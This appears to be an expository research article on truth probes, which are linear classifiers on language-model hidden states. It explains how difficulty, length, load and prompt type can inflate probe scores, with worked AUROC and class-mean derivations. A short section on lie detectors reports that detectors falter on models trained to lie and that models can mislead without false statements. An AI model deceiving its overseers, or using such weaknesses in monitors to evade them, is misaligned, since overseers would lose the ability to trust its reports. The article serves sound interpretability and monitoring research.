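# Separating difficulty, length and load from correctness in truth probes

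## What a truth probe is and what else it might read

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to score whether a statement is true or an answer is right. Researchers build these probes because a model's text is a poor guide to its mistakes. A chatbot can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and asking it whether the sentence is true only produces more text with the same weaknesses. If the model computes something like a judgment of truth while generating its output, a probe might recover it.

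A model's internal activations carry much more than any signal of whether an answer is correct. A probe learns whatever separates correct from wrong answers in its training data. If most of the wrong answers came from hard questions, the probe can separate the two quite well by detecting difficulty, and its score can look as good as if it had detected truth.

### From text to hidden state to score

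A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states in this model.

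A probe usually reads just one of these vectors. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "Paris is in France", the vector over "Paris" is unaffected by the later word "France", while the vector over the final token can draw on the whole sentence. Researchers therefore tend to probe the last token. The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements of simple fact separate in early to middle layers, and true and false sums in much later ones.

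Most truth probes are linear. Write h for the hidden state; the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, the standard fitting method, picks w and b so that p comes out near 1 on training examples with the label "true" and near 0 on the others. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states. People in the field call it a truth direction, which rather assumes the answer.

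A simpler method is to average the hidden states of the true examples (μ⁺) and those of the false examples (μ⁻), then take the difference, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that this can recover the truth direction better than logistic regression does. When another feature's direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to reduce interference from that feature, and the tilted w may classify well while pointing away from the truth direction. But if the true examples are shorter on average and the hidden states encode length, the difference of means contains length as well as truth.

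Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six right–wrong pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. An AUROC near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed, so the scores carry as much information about correctness as they would with an AUROC near 1.

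### Statement truth and answer correctness

The term "truth probing" covers two tasks. In one, researchers give the model a complete sentence, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and the probe predicts statement truth, or whether the sentence is true. In the other, the model answers a question itself and the probe predicts answer correctness, or whether its answer is right. Marks and Tegmark studied only the first, and under their definition a question followed by its answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France", has no truth value.

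A correctness label exists only after a particular model has made an attempt, unlike a statement's truth label, which is fixed before any model processes the statement. Anything that makes that model more likely to err will therefore correlate with the correctness label.

Researchers can probe for correctness before the model writes an answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies a probe to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, for 444 programming tasks, to predict whether the model's first attempt will work. Since no program exists yet, the probe is forecasting how the model will do on the task, not evaluating finished work.

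It is also unclear why a model would encode correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that some hidden state must encode whether the model will refuse a question or make something up, because the model makes that decision internally, but that correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". In the paper's experiments, predictors using hidden states beat the best predictor built from the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

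### A short history

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a probe without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes–no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". Subtracting the average of each group is meant to hide which ending a statement has. The method then looks for a probe that makes the following small:

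[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. The argument was that truth has this structure and few other features do. The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Prompts full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's accuracy.

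Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labelled data. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, from cities to chemical elements, then trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. They also shuffled the labels to see how much the classifier could memorise, a check related to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels. Results were weaker on sentences a model had written, where the best probe reached 64% with the usual cut-off of 0.5 and 71% after they raised the cut-off to about 0.88.

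Testing on an unseen topic stops a probe from relying on facts about cities, but not from relying on features that all six topics share. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on a larger model and tested them on statements negated with the word "not". Probes that scored 81–83% on scientific facts scored 37–41% on the negated versions. Adding the un-negated versions of the test sentences and negated sentences from another topic to the training set raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

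A probe that had learned nothing useful would have scored 50%. A score of 37% suggests a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark later proposed "close association" as a candidate, since Beijing and China are closely associated whether the sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it is not.

Contrast-consistent search did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At one layer the probe's output averaged 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones. It was detecting the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the formula as well as truth does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported the same kind of failure more generally in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, where unsupervised methods picked up some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

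Marks and Tegmark answered part of this criticism with simpler, cleaner datasets of statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, many of them with opposites. In the two larger models they studied, a probe trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, though the two datasets have no obvious surface feature in common. They also checked that the probability of the text could not explain the result, and shifted hidden states along the probes' directions to see whether outputs changed. They conceded that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such simple statements.

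Both sides of the dispute seem to have been partly right. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe for plain city statements ranks negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but handles them well from the middle layers on. Transfer has also been a problem for work on answer correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts that Orgad and colleagues found the signal concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer, and that it carried over poorly between datasets.

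### Five things that can pass for correctness

A confound is a variable that correlates with correctness in the data, so a probe can detect it instead of correctness. Negation was the first well-known example, and five others come up often.

Difficulty is how likely the model is to get a question wrong. Researchers measure it by human ratings, by the number of reasoning steps, or by the model's pass rate, which is the share of its attempts at a question that are correct. Difficulty is the main confound for probes of answer correctness. A probe that only distinguishes olympiad problems from times tables will usually predict correctness, because the model gets the times tables right more often. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cites published probes with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, some of which use only the first four tokens of the model's reasoning, and notes that a probe can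 score well across problems by identifying the problem. Difficulty is less of a confound for probes of statement truth if the true and false statements are matched. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of the same table, so "the atomic number of hydrogen is 1" and "the atomic number of hydrogen is 34" require the same piece of knowledge.

Length is the number of tokens in the prompt, the statement or the answer, and it matters which one is meant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that long solutions go wrong more often. A probe that registers only how long the model has been writing will therefore seem to detect errors. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicted success above chance. Statement length can affect a probe through the probability the model gives the statement. One of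 Azaria and Mitchell's models gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The second sentence is longer, which lowers its probability because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

Load is the demand that a task's presentation adds, through distractors, side tasks or shuffled order, while the underlying problem stays the same. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) take the idea from psychology, which distinguishes it from the difficulty of the task itself. They gave five models maths word problems with the steps in order, then with the steps mixed in among those of other problems in the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, though the problems and answers were the same and the prompts did not get longer. In a dataset with both kinds of prompt, a probe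 could predict many errors just by detecting whether the steps were scrambled. Load can also affect accuracy differently from difficulty. In *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark that varies the two separately, most models' accuracy fell steadily as the puzzles got harder, but typically fell and then rose as the proportion of relevant to irrelevant material increased.

Prompt type is the template, instruction or format in which a statement or question appears. If the true statements in a training set all follow an instruction to be honest and the false ones all follow an instruction to lie, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. This problem can affect both kinds of probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on the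 answers. Many failed, particularly when right and wrong answers came under the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label.

Example count is the number of worked examples or other instances in the prompt before the target question. A probe could mark answers as wrong because the prompt held two hundred items instead of two. Example count is distinct from length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), success correlated more strongly with the number of instances (−0.61) than with context length (−0.37), and length explained little when the number of instances was held fixed.

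The five confounds overlap. Prompts with more items are longer, and harder questions get longer answers, so removing one confound from a dataset may not remove its effect, which can persist through another.

### Lie detectors, error alarms and difficulty meters

Azaria and Mitchell imagined a probe running alongside a chatbot, marking false sentences or deleting them before the user reads them. If such a probe reads only difficulty, it will flag correct answers to hard questions and miss errors on easy ones. It can still score well when tested across tasks of varying difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor given only the task's difficulty, with no access to the current run, reached an AUROC of 0.945 across tasks. The same predictor scored exactly 0.5, which is chance level, at separating failed from successful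 runs of the same task.

The problem is worse for lie detection. A model that lies could have given the right answer, so the question may well be easy, and a probe that reads difficulty may miss the lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities performed much worse on 13 models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. The drop does not show which confound, if any, was responsible, but Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

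A probe that reads only difficulty can still be useful. An operator can use it to send hard questions to a stronger model, to have the model abstain, or to decide how much computation to use. Bulut notes that some serving systems already allocate computation based on early signals of this sort. These decisions are about the question, so it hardly matters whether the score also reflects the model's attempt to answer it. But such a probe can't pick the right answer from ten attempts at the same question, because it gives all ten the same score.

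## Why a high score does not show what a probe reads

A probe can reach a pooled AUROC of 0.90 even if it gives all ten attempts at each question the same score. Bulut uses arithmetic to explain how, sorting the pairs of right and wrong attempts that AUROC counts. A separate calculation of how averaging produces a probe's direction shows that even a probe that picks up truth can give more weight to a confound than to truth.

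### Sorting the pairs

If the data contain several attempts at each question, some right–wrong pairs consist of two attempts at the same question and the others of attempts at different questions. Let λ be the share of same-question pairs. The average over all pairs is then a weighted average of the two groups, which gives Bulut's formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

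λ is the number of right attempts times the number of wrong attempts on each question, summed over all questions, then divided by the total number of right attempts times the total number of wrong attempts.

Any score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at that question. Every same-question pair is therefore a tie, which counts as half, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

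Suppose a model gets an easy question right in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one right in 1 of 10. A score gives 1 to every attempt at the easy question and 0 to every attempt at the hard one. There are 10 right and 10 wrong attempts, which make 100 pairs. The easy question supplies 9 × 1 same-question pairs and the hard one 1 × 9, so λ = 0.18. The other 82 pairs combine the two questions. In 81 of them the right answer belongs to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question, so the score ranks them correctly. In the last pair it is the other way round. The between-question AUROC is therefore 81/82, about 0.99, and

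pooled AUROC = 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90

The score was high even though it used no information from any attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports the same case in real data, in which a coding agent solved one task from the web framework Django nine times out of ten and another only once.

λ shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. If N questions have the same number of attempts and the same pass rate, λ is 1/N, and differences in pass rate make it smaller (0.18 instead of 0.5 in the example). In one of that paper's datasets, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, λ was 0.00068. Replacing a monitor that guesses between attempts at the same task with one that always ranks them correctly would raise the pooled AUROC there by 0.00034, if the between-task part stayed the same.

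Many probing studies collect just one attempt per question. Then λ = 0, and the pooled AUROC is the between-question AUROC. Both a real signal about the attempt and the question's difficulty would raise that figure, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. Bulut also shows how high difficulty alone can push it. If attempts at a question succeed independently with a fixed probability, no question-only score can rank between-question pairs better than that probability does. On public data, even a rough estimate of that probability scored within the range reported for published probes.

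This estimate is usually the pass rate on the model's other attempts, leaving out the one being scored, so it varies within a question. For the easy question above, each right attempt has 8 right answers among the other nine, while the wrong attempt has 9. The wrong attempt therefore scores higher than every right one, which makes the within-question AUROC 0 and lowers the pooled AUROC in the example to 0.81. The zero is an artefact of leaving out the scored attempt, since a score with no information about the attempt should have a within-question AUROC of 0.5.

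The formula is exact only if each question is weighted by its number of right–wrong pairs. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) weights every question equally, which keeps a few questions from dominating but means that the parts no longer add up to the pooled figure. The paper tests certainty scores computed from token probabilities instead of testing probes, and it finds the same split. For all five models and all four scores, certainty was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

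The same decomposition can be used outside language models. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) split AUROC by demographic group instead of by question. They fitted a risk score to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Its AUROC was similar within each group, at 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than white defendants who did in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the groups were swapped. The problem here does not show up in the within-group figures, whereas with probes the between-question figure is usually the misleading one.

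### What averaging puts into the direction

So far the trouble has been in the test score. A confound can also enter earlier, when researchers fit the probe. Take the difference-of-means probe, also called a class-mean probe, and suppose the hidden states have the form

h = a·y + b·z + noise

The label y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The confound z is coded the same way, for example +1 for a short statement and −1 for a long one. The model encodes y along the vector a and z along the vector b, which is not the constant b from the earlier probe formula. The noise averages to zero for every combination of y and z. We assume that both values of y are equally common, as are both values of z, and write ρ for the correlation between y and z. When ρ = 0.5, z agrees with y in three-quarters of the examples.

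Among true statements y averages 1 and z averages ρ. Among false ones they average −1 and −ρ. So

μ⁺ = a + ρb

μ⁻ = −a − ρb

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2(a + ρb)

The factor of 2 does not affect the ranking, so the probe's direction is a + ρb. If z is unbalanced, the covariance of y and z takes the place of ρ. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove ρb, because it is part of what the averages converge to. When Marks and Tegmark argued for the class-mean probe, they considered a second feature that varies independently of truth, so ρ = 0 and the direction is a, as they wanted.

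Let a and b be at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2, and let ρ = 0.5. Then w = a + ρb gives w·h = |a|²y + ρ|b|²z + noise = y + 2z + noise.

| Statement | Share of the data | Score (without noise) |
|---|---|---|
| True, z = +1 | 3/8 | 3 |
| False, z = +1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| True, z = −1 | 1/8 | −1 |
| False, z = −1 | 3/8 | −3 |

At either value of z, true statements score higher than false ones. But a true statement with z = −1 scores below a false one with z = +1, so the probe ranks statements in reverse when the confound opposes truth. This has little effect on the result of an ordinary test, because such a pair occurs with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which leaves an AUROC of 15/16, or about 0.94. Noise moves the AUROC for each of these comparisons towards 0.5 but not past it.

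If a and b are at right angles, the reversal occurs whenever ρ|b|² is greater than |a|². In the example, this happens for any ρ above 0.25, which is when the confound agrees with truth in more than 62.5% of cases. A fairly weak correlation in the data can therefore make the probe read mainly the confound if the model encodes the confound strongly.

### Other ways of fitting the probe

Marks and Tegmark also describe a corrected class-mean probe, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within the true examples and within the false examples. In the example, if the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the corrected score is y + 0.5z and the reversal disappears. The reversal returns once the noise variance exceeds 3. They used the corrected probe only on test data from the same source as the training data. On other datasets, where a confound is most likely to change its relation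 to truth, they used the plain difference of means.

Logistic regression tends to favour features with large values, because researchers usually penalise large weights and such a feature needs only a small weight to move the score. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated almost the same model as above, with a confound that agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the real feature. The fitted probe relied heavily on the confound. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, greatly reduced this reliance without anyone identifying the confound.

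Whitening does not bring the confound's weight to zero. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the weights on whitened data in the limit of many examples and dimensions. With their simulation's settings, where the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the confound contributes about 2% as much to the score as the real feature. With a standard deviation of 1, the same formula gives 59%. If the hidden states encode truth noisily, the confound helps to predict the label, so a well-fitted probe will give it some weight.

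A probe can also use a feature that is merely correlated with truth, even when the model's features for truth separate true from false statements perfectly. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) considered a concept whose own features separate the two classes perfectly, so a correlated feature could not improve accuracy. They proved that a maximum-margin classifier, which logistic regression approaches on separable data, will still give the correlated feature some weight if it separates the examples nearest the boundary. Using the feature moves those examples further from the boundary, and the classifier is trained to maximise that distance.

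### Ruling out a confound

With one attempt per question there is no within-question AUROC to compute, so researchers have to compare the probe with a predictor that knows the confound. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of the best such predictor the floor. In terms of R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where T is the target and O is the restricted input, such as the question's text or its length. A probe at or below the floor gives no evidence of anything beyond O. In the worked example z alone has an AUROC of 0.75, so the probe's 0.94 clears the floor comfortably and shows that the hidden states contain more than z. It does not show that the probe mostly reads truth, since z has twice the weight of y.

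A probe can also score below the baseline and still contain new information, if it tracks the confound poorly and truth slightly. It is therefore more informative to add the probe's score to the baseline and test whether the combination predicts better than the baseline alone. Both tests depend on the quality of the baseline. If the baseline measures difficulty poorly, a probe can improve the prediction just by measuring difficulty better.

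Garg pairs the floor with a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input, because the same raw score can mean different things on different data. In one experiment with small transformers, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on data unlike the training data, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling (78% before, 82% after), so the lower R² did not show that the representation had degraded.

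When there are several attempts per question, researchers can hold difficulty, topic and prompt length fixed by comparing attempts at the same question. In the formula, two examples with the same z differ only by 2a plus noise, so the b term cancels and z cannot produce the ranking. When Bulut applied this method to a reconstruction of a published probe, the AUROC fell to chance. However, the method can use only questions with both right and wrong attempts. With ten attempts, a question with a pass rate of 0.9 has a 65% chance of producing both, and one with a pass rate of 0.99 has about a 10% chance.

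Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls only for properties of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* made this comparison and found that the right answer stated its result later in 78% of 237 pairs. A probe could separate many of those pairs by timing.

A stricter test uses data in which the confound is negatively correlated with truth. Marks and Tegmark had such data for text probability. In their largest model, a statement's log-probability correlated with its truth at 0.85 for sentences placing cities in countries, and at −0.63 for the same sentences with "not" added. A probe trained on non-factual text to tell likely endings from unlikely ones did well on Spanish translations, where more probable statements tend to be true, and worse than chance on some datasets where they tend to be false.

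Training on data with opposite correlations can also help. Mixing equal amounts of data with ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5 makes the average correlation zero, so the class-mean direction becomes *a*. Marks and Tegmark give much the same explanation for why their probes generalised better after training on statements together with their opposites.

These tests can disagree about the same probe. The probe in the worked example beats the baseline and ranks perfectly with z fixed, but it ranks every pair wrongly when z opposes y and there is no noise. Beating the baseline and ranking well at fixed z both show that some information about truth is present. Only the opposed data show whether the truth signal or the confound is stronger, and even a probe that passes that test may contain a good deal of the confound, as a score of y + 0.5z does.

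None of this shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. To find out, researchers have to intervene. They can change z in the text without changing the statement's truth, and measure how far the score moves. In the example, flipping z moves the score by 4, while flipping the statement's truth moves it by 2. Researchers can also change the hidden state and watch the model's output, but adding the mixed direction a + ρb adds some of the confound along with truth, so the output may change because of either.

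Removing the direction can be worse. Projecting a + 0.5b out of the hidden states in the example leaves

a·(y/2 − z) + b·(z/2 − y/4)

plus noise. The amount of a, which used to be y, is now y/2 − z, and its sign is always the opposite of z's. Any later layer that looks for truth along a would now get the confound, reversed. The output would probably change a great deal, and a researcher could easily take this as proof that the model had been using truth. Kumar and colleagues proved that a standard removal method, which repeatedly fits a probe and projects out its direction, mixes features in this way.

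### When the confound transfers too

Researchers often test a probe on a new dataset and treat success there as evidence that it reads truth. Suppose the model encodes truth and the confound along the same a and b in the new data, still at right angles, but that their correlation is now ρ′. The gap between the average scores of true and false statements is then

2(|a|² + ρρ′|b|²)

If the model doesn't encode truth at all, then a = 0 and the gap becomes 2ρρ′|b|². This is still positive if the confound correlates with truth in the same direction in both datasets, so the probe transfers even though it doesn't detect truth. For example, if short statements tend to be true in both datasets, a probe for length will work on both.

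*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. A classifier trained on them could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or the object's location, and a test set of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules. New data can reveal that a classifier relies on a confound only if they break the link between that confound and the label. A new set with objects of random size would reveal a classifier that counts white pixels, but not one that uses location, which is what a standard network actually learned.

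In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) take transfer across datasets as a sign that their probe of answer correctness reads something deeper than features peculiar to one dataset. They fitted a class-mean probe on trivia questions, using the hidden state at the end of each question and one answer per question. The probe also predicted success on questions about cities' countries and famous people's birth years, beating the best of their baselines by 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities and 10 to 22 on people. Their comparison with classifiers that use embeddings of the question's text supports their interpretation, because those classifiers did as well as the probe or slightly better on trivia but transferred much worse.

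A probe that transfers across datasets may still be reading difficulty, since questions vary in difficulty in all of them. The probe reads the hidden state before the model generates an answer, so what transfers has to be information about the question as this model processes it. One candidate is the model's familiarity with the name in the question, which would plausibly predict success on trivia, cities and birth years. Familiarity should matter much less for school maths word problems, and the probe did fail on those.

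A probe's failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may encode truth differently in the new data. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer at which true and false examples become separable differs between city statements and sums. A probe fitted to one could then fail on the other even if neither dataset has a confound.

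## Difficulty, length and load can be read from hidden states

A confound can mislead a linear probe only if the hidden states encode it. In the class-mean direction a + ρb, the second term vanishes when b is zero, however closely the confound follows truth in the data. Researchers have tested whether b is zero by training probes to predict difficulty, length or load instead of truth. The probes could predict all three, often from hidden states before the model began its answer. Only a causal test, such as steering, could show whether the model uses this information.

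### Difficulty before the first word of the answer

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tested 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on questions that already had difficulty scores. The scores for the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and Codeforces, a programming contest site, reflect how well people did, while those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, reflect how well other language models did. A linear probe predicted each question's score from the hidden state at one of the last tokens of the prompt.

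Lugoloobi and Russell measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The best probe reached 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of many layers, token positions and models. Small models encode human difficulty nearly as well as large ones. On AMC, every model scored at least 0.82, and a curve fitted to the gap between each model's score and 1 shows that a model with ten times as many parameters closes only about a tenth of that gap.

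They conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty derived from other models. But AMC and GSM8K contain different questions, and GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, which leaves less variation in difficulty to rank. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC questions. Probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own pass rate. The lowest figure was for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning effort.

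Part of this shortfall must be noise in the labels, because the pass rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from only five attempts per question. Noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the pass rates for the two Qwen models came from 50 attempts and their probes still reached only 0.64. Much of human difficulty can also be predicted from a question's wording. A predictor that used only the question's words, with more weight on rare ones, reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty but at most 0.47 for the pass rate.

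The model's own pass rate is the measure of difficulty that matters most for a probe of answer correctness. Bulut's rough estimate of this rate predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Human difficulty ratings are a poor substitute. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human ratings did at every level of reasoning effort. If researchers control only for human ratings, a correctness probe can still outperform that control by using the part of difficulty specific to the model. This part seems to grow as models reason for longer, since the correlation between the difficulty their probe predicted and human ratings fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

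Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, fitted a linear regression to predict a problem's difficulty from the hidden state at its last token. They used DeepMath, a set of mostly olympiad-style problems with numerical difficulty labels. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average prediction rose steadily from 2.7 for problems labelled 3 to 9.6 for problems labelled 9. These averages do not show how well the probe ranks individual problems.

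Lee and colleagues tested the probe on unfamiliar data, GSM8K, and it gave those problems low difficulty scores, as they expected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GSM8K has no comparable difficulty labels, and a probe that only distinguished its stories about everyday quantities from olympiad notation would have given the same result.

### Measures of difficulty disagree

Whether researchers have controlled for difficulty depends on how they measure it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight language models 500 problems from AMC and 500 from HARP, another maths benchmark. They defined difficulty as an error rate:

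difficulty of a problem = number of models that got it wrong / number of models

The Spearman correlation between this error rate and human difficulty labels was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on AMC. Squaring these correlations shows that one ranking predicts about 13% of the variance in the other on HARP and 29% on AMC. Some of the disagreement is noise, since eight models allow only nine possible error rates. Even so, regressing out the human labels would leave most of the variation in model error rates for a probe to read.

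A third measure is the number of steps a problem requires. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) proposes counting the steps in a model's written reasoning, arguing that a problem is harder if it needs more intermediate conclusions. This works better for algebra than for trivia, because recalling an obscure politician's year of birth takes only one step, yet most models will get it wrong. Written reasoning can also contain more steps than the problem needs. Lee and colleagues point out that models such as DeepSeek-R1 often reach the answer early and then keep exploring other approaches.

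Bao and colleagues measured the length of each model's solution in tokens rather than steps. Length's correlation with the other models' error rate averaged 0.573 on HARP and 0.489 on AMC. On only the problems that the model had solved, the averages were 0.481 and 0.588. A long solution is therefore a sign of a hard problem even when the answer is right, so a probe that reads solution length will also pick up some difficulty.

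Even puzzles designed to keep these quantities apart cannot do so under every definition. Each puzzle in *CogniLoad* describes several people, lists changes to what they wear, eat or listen to, and ends with a question about one of them. Its designers can set three things independently:

- the complexity of the puzzle, which covers the number of people and attributes and the number of conditions in each statement;
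- the number of statements, from 20 to 250;
- the share of statements that affect the person in the question.

They call the first difficulty and the second length. But if half of the statements affect the person in question, going from 20 statements to 250 raises the number of relevant changes from 10 to 125, which makes the puzzle much harder if difficulty is measured in steps.

The distinction matters because the number of statements had the largest effect of the three on accuracy. Most of the 22 models lost accuracy fastest between 20 and 50 statements. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 71% to 40%, while GPT-5 fell only from 100% to 98%. *CogniLoad* measures accuracy, not hidden states, so it cannot show whether a probe on these puzzles would detect the amount of text or the number of relevant changes.

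### How much of the answer is left

Partway through an answer, a model could encode length as the amount it has already written, the total length of the answer, or the amount still to come. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, predicted the length of the finished response from hidden states at its first and last tokens. At the last token, this length is just the amount of text already written, and shallow layers of Qwen2.5-7B encoded it. At the first token, the model has to anticipate the length, and only deeper layers encoded it.

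The most detailed evidence on anticipated length comes from Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*. Their target is the number of tokens remaining after position t in an answer of T tokens:

r_t = T − t

They trained two linear probes on hidden states from all layers. The first predicts the total length T from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The second predicts r_t from the hidden state at any point in the answer. The main experiments cover seven datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the datasets contain ordinary questions. In the other two, the model is told to count up or down, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer.

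Average error can be low simply because the answers have similar lengths, so Merzouk and colleagues compared the probes with the best constant guess, the median length in the test data. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this guess was off by an average of 58.7 tokens at the end of the prompt. A predictor given the prompt's length and words was off by 50.5 tokens, and the probe by 42.3. The text-based predictor therefore achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

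A predictor that uses only the prompt can't predict answer length perfectly, because the model writes answers of different lengths to the same question. To estimate the lowest error such a predictor could reach, Merzouk and colleagues drew ten new answers per question and compared the length of each with the median length of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens. By this estimate, the probe achieved 69% of the possible reduction in error relative to the constant guess.

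The second probe needed a stricter comparison, because a predictor could estimate the total length at the start and subtract one for every token. On the same model and dataset, this countdown was wrong by 44.0 tokens on average and the second probe by 36.6. The second probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them. So in most cases, the hidden states contain an estimate of the remaining length that changes as the answer develops.

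They also tested probes on datasets other than the one used for training. Each probe had to beat the best constant guess for the new dataset without having seen any of its answer lengths, which is a demanding standard. Probes trained on ordinary questions met it in 29 of 44 cases, compared with 2 of 28 for probes trained on the counting tasks. In both of those 2 cases, the probe was trained on counting up and tested on counting down. The counting probes plausibly did worse because their prompts state the number that fixes the length, so a probe can learn to read only that number.

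The transfer between ordinary datasets is the relevant result for truth probes, because a correctness probe that reads anticipated length could transfer in the same way. This evidence is limited because probes transferred to GSM8K in only two of six attempts, and because the experiments excluded answers that the model had not finished within 1,024 tokens. That exclusion removed between 31% and 37.5% of Llama's answers on the dataset with the longest reasoning.

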